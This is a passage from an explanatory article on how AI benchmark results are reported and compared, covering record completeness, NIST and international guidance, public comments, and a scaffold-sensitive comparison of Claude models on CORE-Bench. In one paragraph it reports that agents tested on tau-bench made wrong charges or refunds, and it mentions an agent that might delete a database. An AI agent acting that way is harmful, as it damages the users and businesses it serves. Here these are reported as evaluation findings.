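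A detail missing from the collection may still be public elsewhere. Every agent result in it lacked a plan and limits, for example, but Epoch AI publishes the token limits for its SWE-bench runs. Reuel and colleagues argue that any site using the same sources would have the same gaps. This is probably true, but a site that also searched appendices and code might have fewer.

The median benchmark had information for 3 of the 28 fields, a completeness score of 10.7%. Many of these fields come from a separate set of benchmark descriptions, which covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. A benchmark without such a description can therefore have a low score even if its designers documented it well in their own paper.

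The most useful finding may be that other groups seldom check a reported score. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Different organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them (52%).

This is a high rate of disagreement, but the 181 cases aren't a random sample, and one threshold doesn't suit every test. If 5% means 5 points of accuracy, a gap just large enough to trigger a warning could be chance on a small test such as GPQA Diamond, while a 4-point gap on MMLU triggers no warning even though it almost certainly isn't chance. Basing the threshold on the standard error would fix both problems, but many records don't include one.

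Neither project can recover a setting that nobody recorded, and recording every setting doesn't fix a bad test. It is also uncertain whether publicity will improve reporting. Batzner told IBM Research that "once the community sets a new standard, reporting practices shift". EvalEval, the coalition behind both projects, asks developers to submit their results with the missing settings, but its site doesn't assign grades or rank anyone on completeness. Developers therefore lose little by withholding their settings.

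### Official guidance

Governments could apply more pressure, but most of their guidance is voluntary. NIST released the main American document, NIST AI 800-2, as a draft in January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. It appears not to have published a final version by early December. The draft is for technical staff and has nine numbered practices on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. It recommends that evaluators consider publishing item-level results as well as averages, and that they qualify their claims. It also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

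NIST has since issued other drafts. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) proposes templates for what developers tell the public. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), released for comment in November, covers tests of how much AI improves what people can do.

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST AI 800-2 but is narrower. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests of a model's capabilities. It excludes tests of safeguards, agents, expert-level skills, a model's tendencies and its effect on human performance, so it doesn't cover jailbreaks or agents that hack, two areas where results are especially hard to compare. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results.

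The guidance is more detailed about what to record. Evaluators should keep every prompt and reply, the judge's output, the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all the settings. They should also note whether developers' safeguards were on, and label each log as a debugging run, a development run or the final test. The labels help prevent anyone from quoting the best of many trial runs as the result. However, the Network doesn't ask evaluators to publish these logs, and other groups can't use unpublished logs to compare scores.

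ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department in a series by Network members, recommends that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. They should withhold material that would help attackers, and keep part of the test set private to limit contamination. If they can't publish a dataset, they should still explain how they created and checked it. They can share more with governments and the developer than with the public.

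ISED also recommends confidence intervals for almost all results. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival's score of 87 is not good evidence that the rival is better. The post reaches this conclusion because the two intervals overlap, a test that works here but is too strict as a general rule. If two models score 80% and 90% on separate sets of 100 questions, their intervals overlap (about 72–88% and 84–96%), but the 10-point difference is twice its standard error of 5 points and just reaches significance. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself.

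The EU goes further than NIST's advice on reproducibility. According to the Network, the EU has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and its chapter on safety and security says that evaluations must show reproducibility, internal validity and external validity (whether the results hold under real-world conditions). Companies choose whether to sign the Code, which they can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A reproducible evaluation isn't necessarily public, since a company could give a regulator everything it needs to repeat a test and still publish only the score.

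### Criticism of the NIST draft

Two of the public comments on NIST AI 800-2 argue that evaluators could follow it carefully and still measure the wrong thing.

Princeton University researchers want reliability to be a standard aim of evaluation alongside accuracy. They would make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also want evaluators to report how much results vary on each task and how serious the failures are, since an agent that occasionally deletes a database can have the same accuracy as one that occasionally returns an answer in the wrong format.

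For the same reason, the researchers think transcripts must be released to judge an agent's safety. In transcripts from tau-bench, a customer-service test, the most common violations they found were wrong charges or refunds, which the final scores did not reveal. They also found that errors in the answer key caused some correct answers to be marked wrong, which made agents look overconfident.

In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other American civil-society groups object that the draft gives too little guidance on testing for discrimination, and that its focus on technical staff leaves out legal and compliance teams. They ask for benchmarks in areas such as housing, lending and employment, with separate results for each legally protected group.

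NFHA had tried the draft's approach on language models that recommend homes to buyers. Staff who read the raw data found invented information and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. The alliance also warns that a provider may withdraw the judge model, which would break the test. Scores from a different judge may not be comparable with the old ones. The letter asks for a documented plan for replacing the judge. The plan could include grading a sample of old replies with both judges before the provider withdraws the old one.

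NIST acknowledges in its announcement that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation aim. But organisations short of time or money may run nothing else, so the draft's choice of what to measure matters more than its limited scope suggests.

### The White House framework

The NIST draft is at least open to criticism. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced American models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the framework covers the models' hacking abilities. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the government did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using the framework. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for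 testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The usual reasons for keeping hacking tasks secret don't apply to basic facts such as how many attempts a model gets or what counts as success. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether a result under the framework can be compared with one from the UK AI Security Institute, or whether two companies ran the same test.

### A checklist for comparing two scores

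The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) includes results for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of whether agents can reproduce the findings of published research. Claude Opus 4.1 and the newer Claude Opus 4.5 each have a score of 42.2% there. A reader might conclude that the newer model is no better at this work. The table applies a checklist to the two scores, using the summary that Batzner and colleagues give:

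| Question | Answer for this pair |
|---|---|
| Are the exact models and providers known? | The models are, but the summary doesn't name the providers |
| Did both models get the same items? | Probably, since both scores are for the same benchmark on the same leaderboard |
| Did both have the same prompt or scaffold? | No: Opus 4.1 used Claude Code, and Opus 4.5 used CORE-Agent |
| Did both have the same limits, settings and number of attempts? | Unknown from the summary |
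| Did the evaluator score both in the same way? | Probably, for the same reason as the items |
| How large is the chance error? | About 7 points for each score, if the test has 45 tasks, which fits the percentages |
| Who reported the scores? | HAL, which is independent of Anthropic |

The difference in scaffolds alone prevents any conclusion about the models. If the third answer had been "yes", the next step would have been to check the logs for the unknown settings.

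In this case, HAL also tested each model with the other scaffold:

| Model | Claude Code | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 42.2% |

With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 leads by 36 points, with a standard error of about 10 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.1 leads by 9 points, which is only four tasks and could easily be due to chance. The newer model is therefore much better with one scaffold and not clearly different with the other. Readers could not have learned either of these things from the two equal scores.

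Those scores are still useful to someone choosing between the two complete agents, Opus 4.1 in Claude Code and Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent. Neither leads in accuracy, but the full test cost $332 with the first and $169 with the second.
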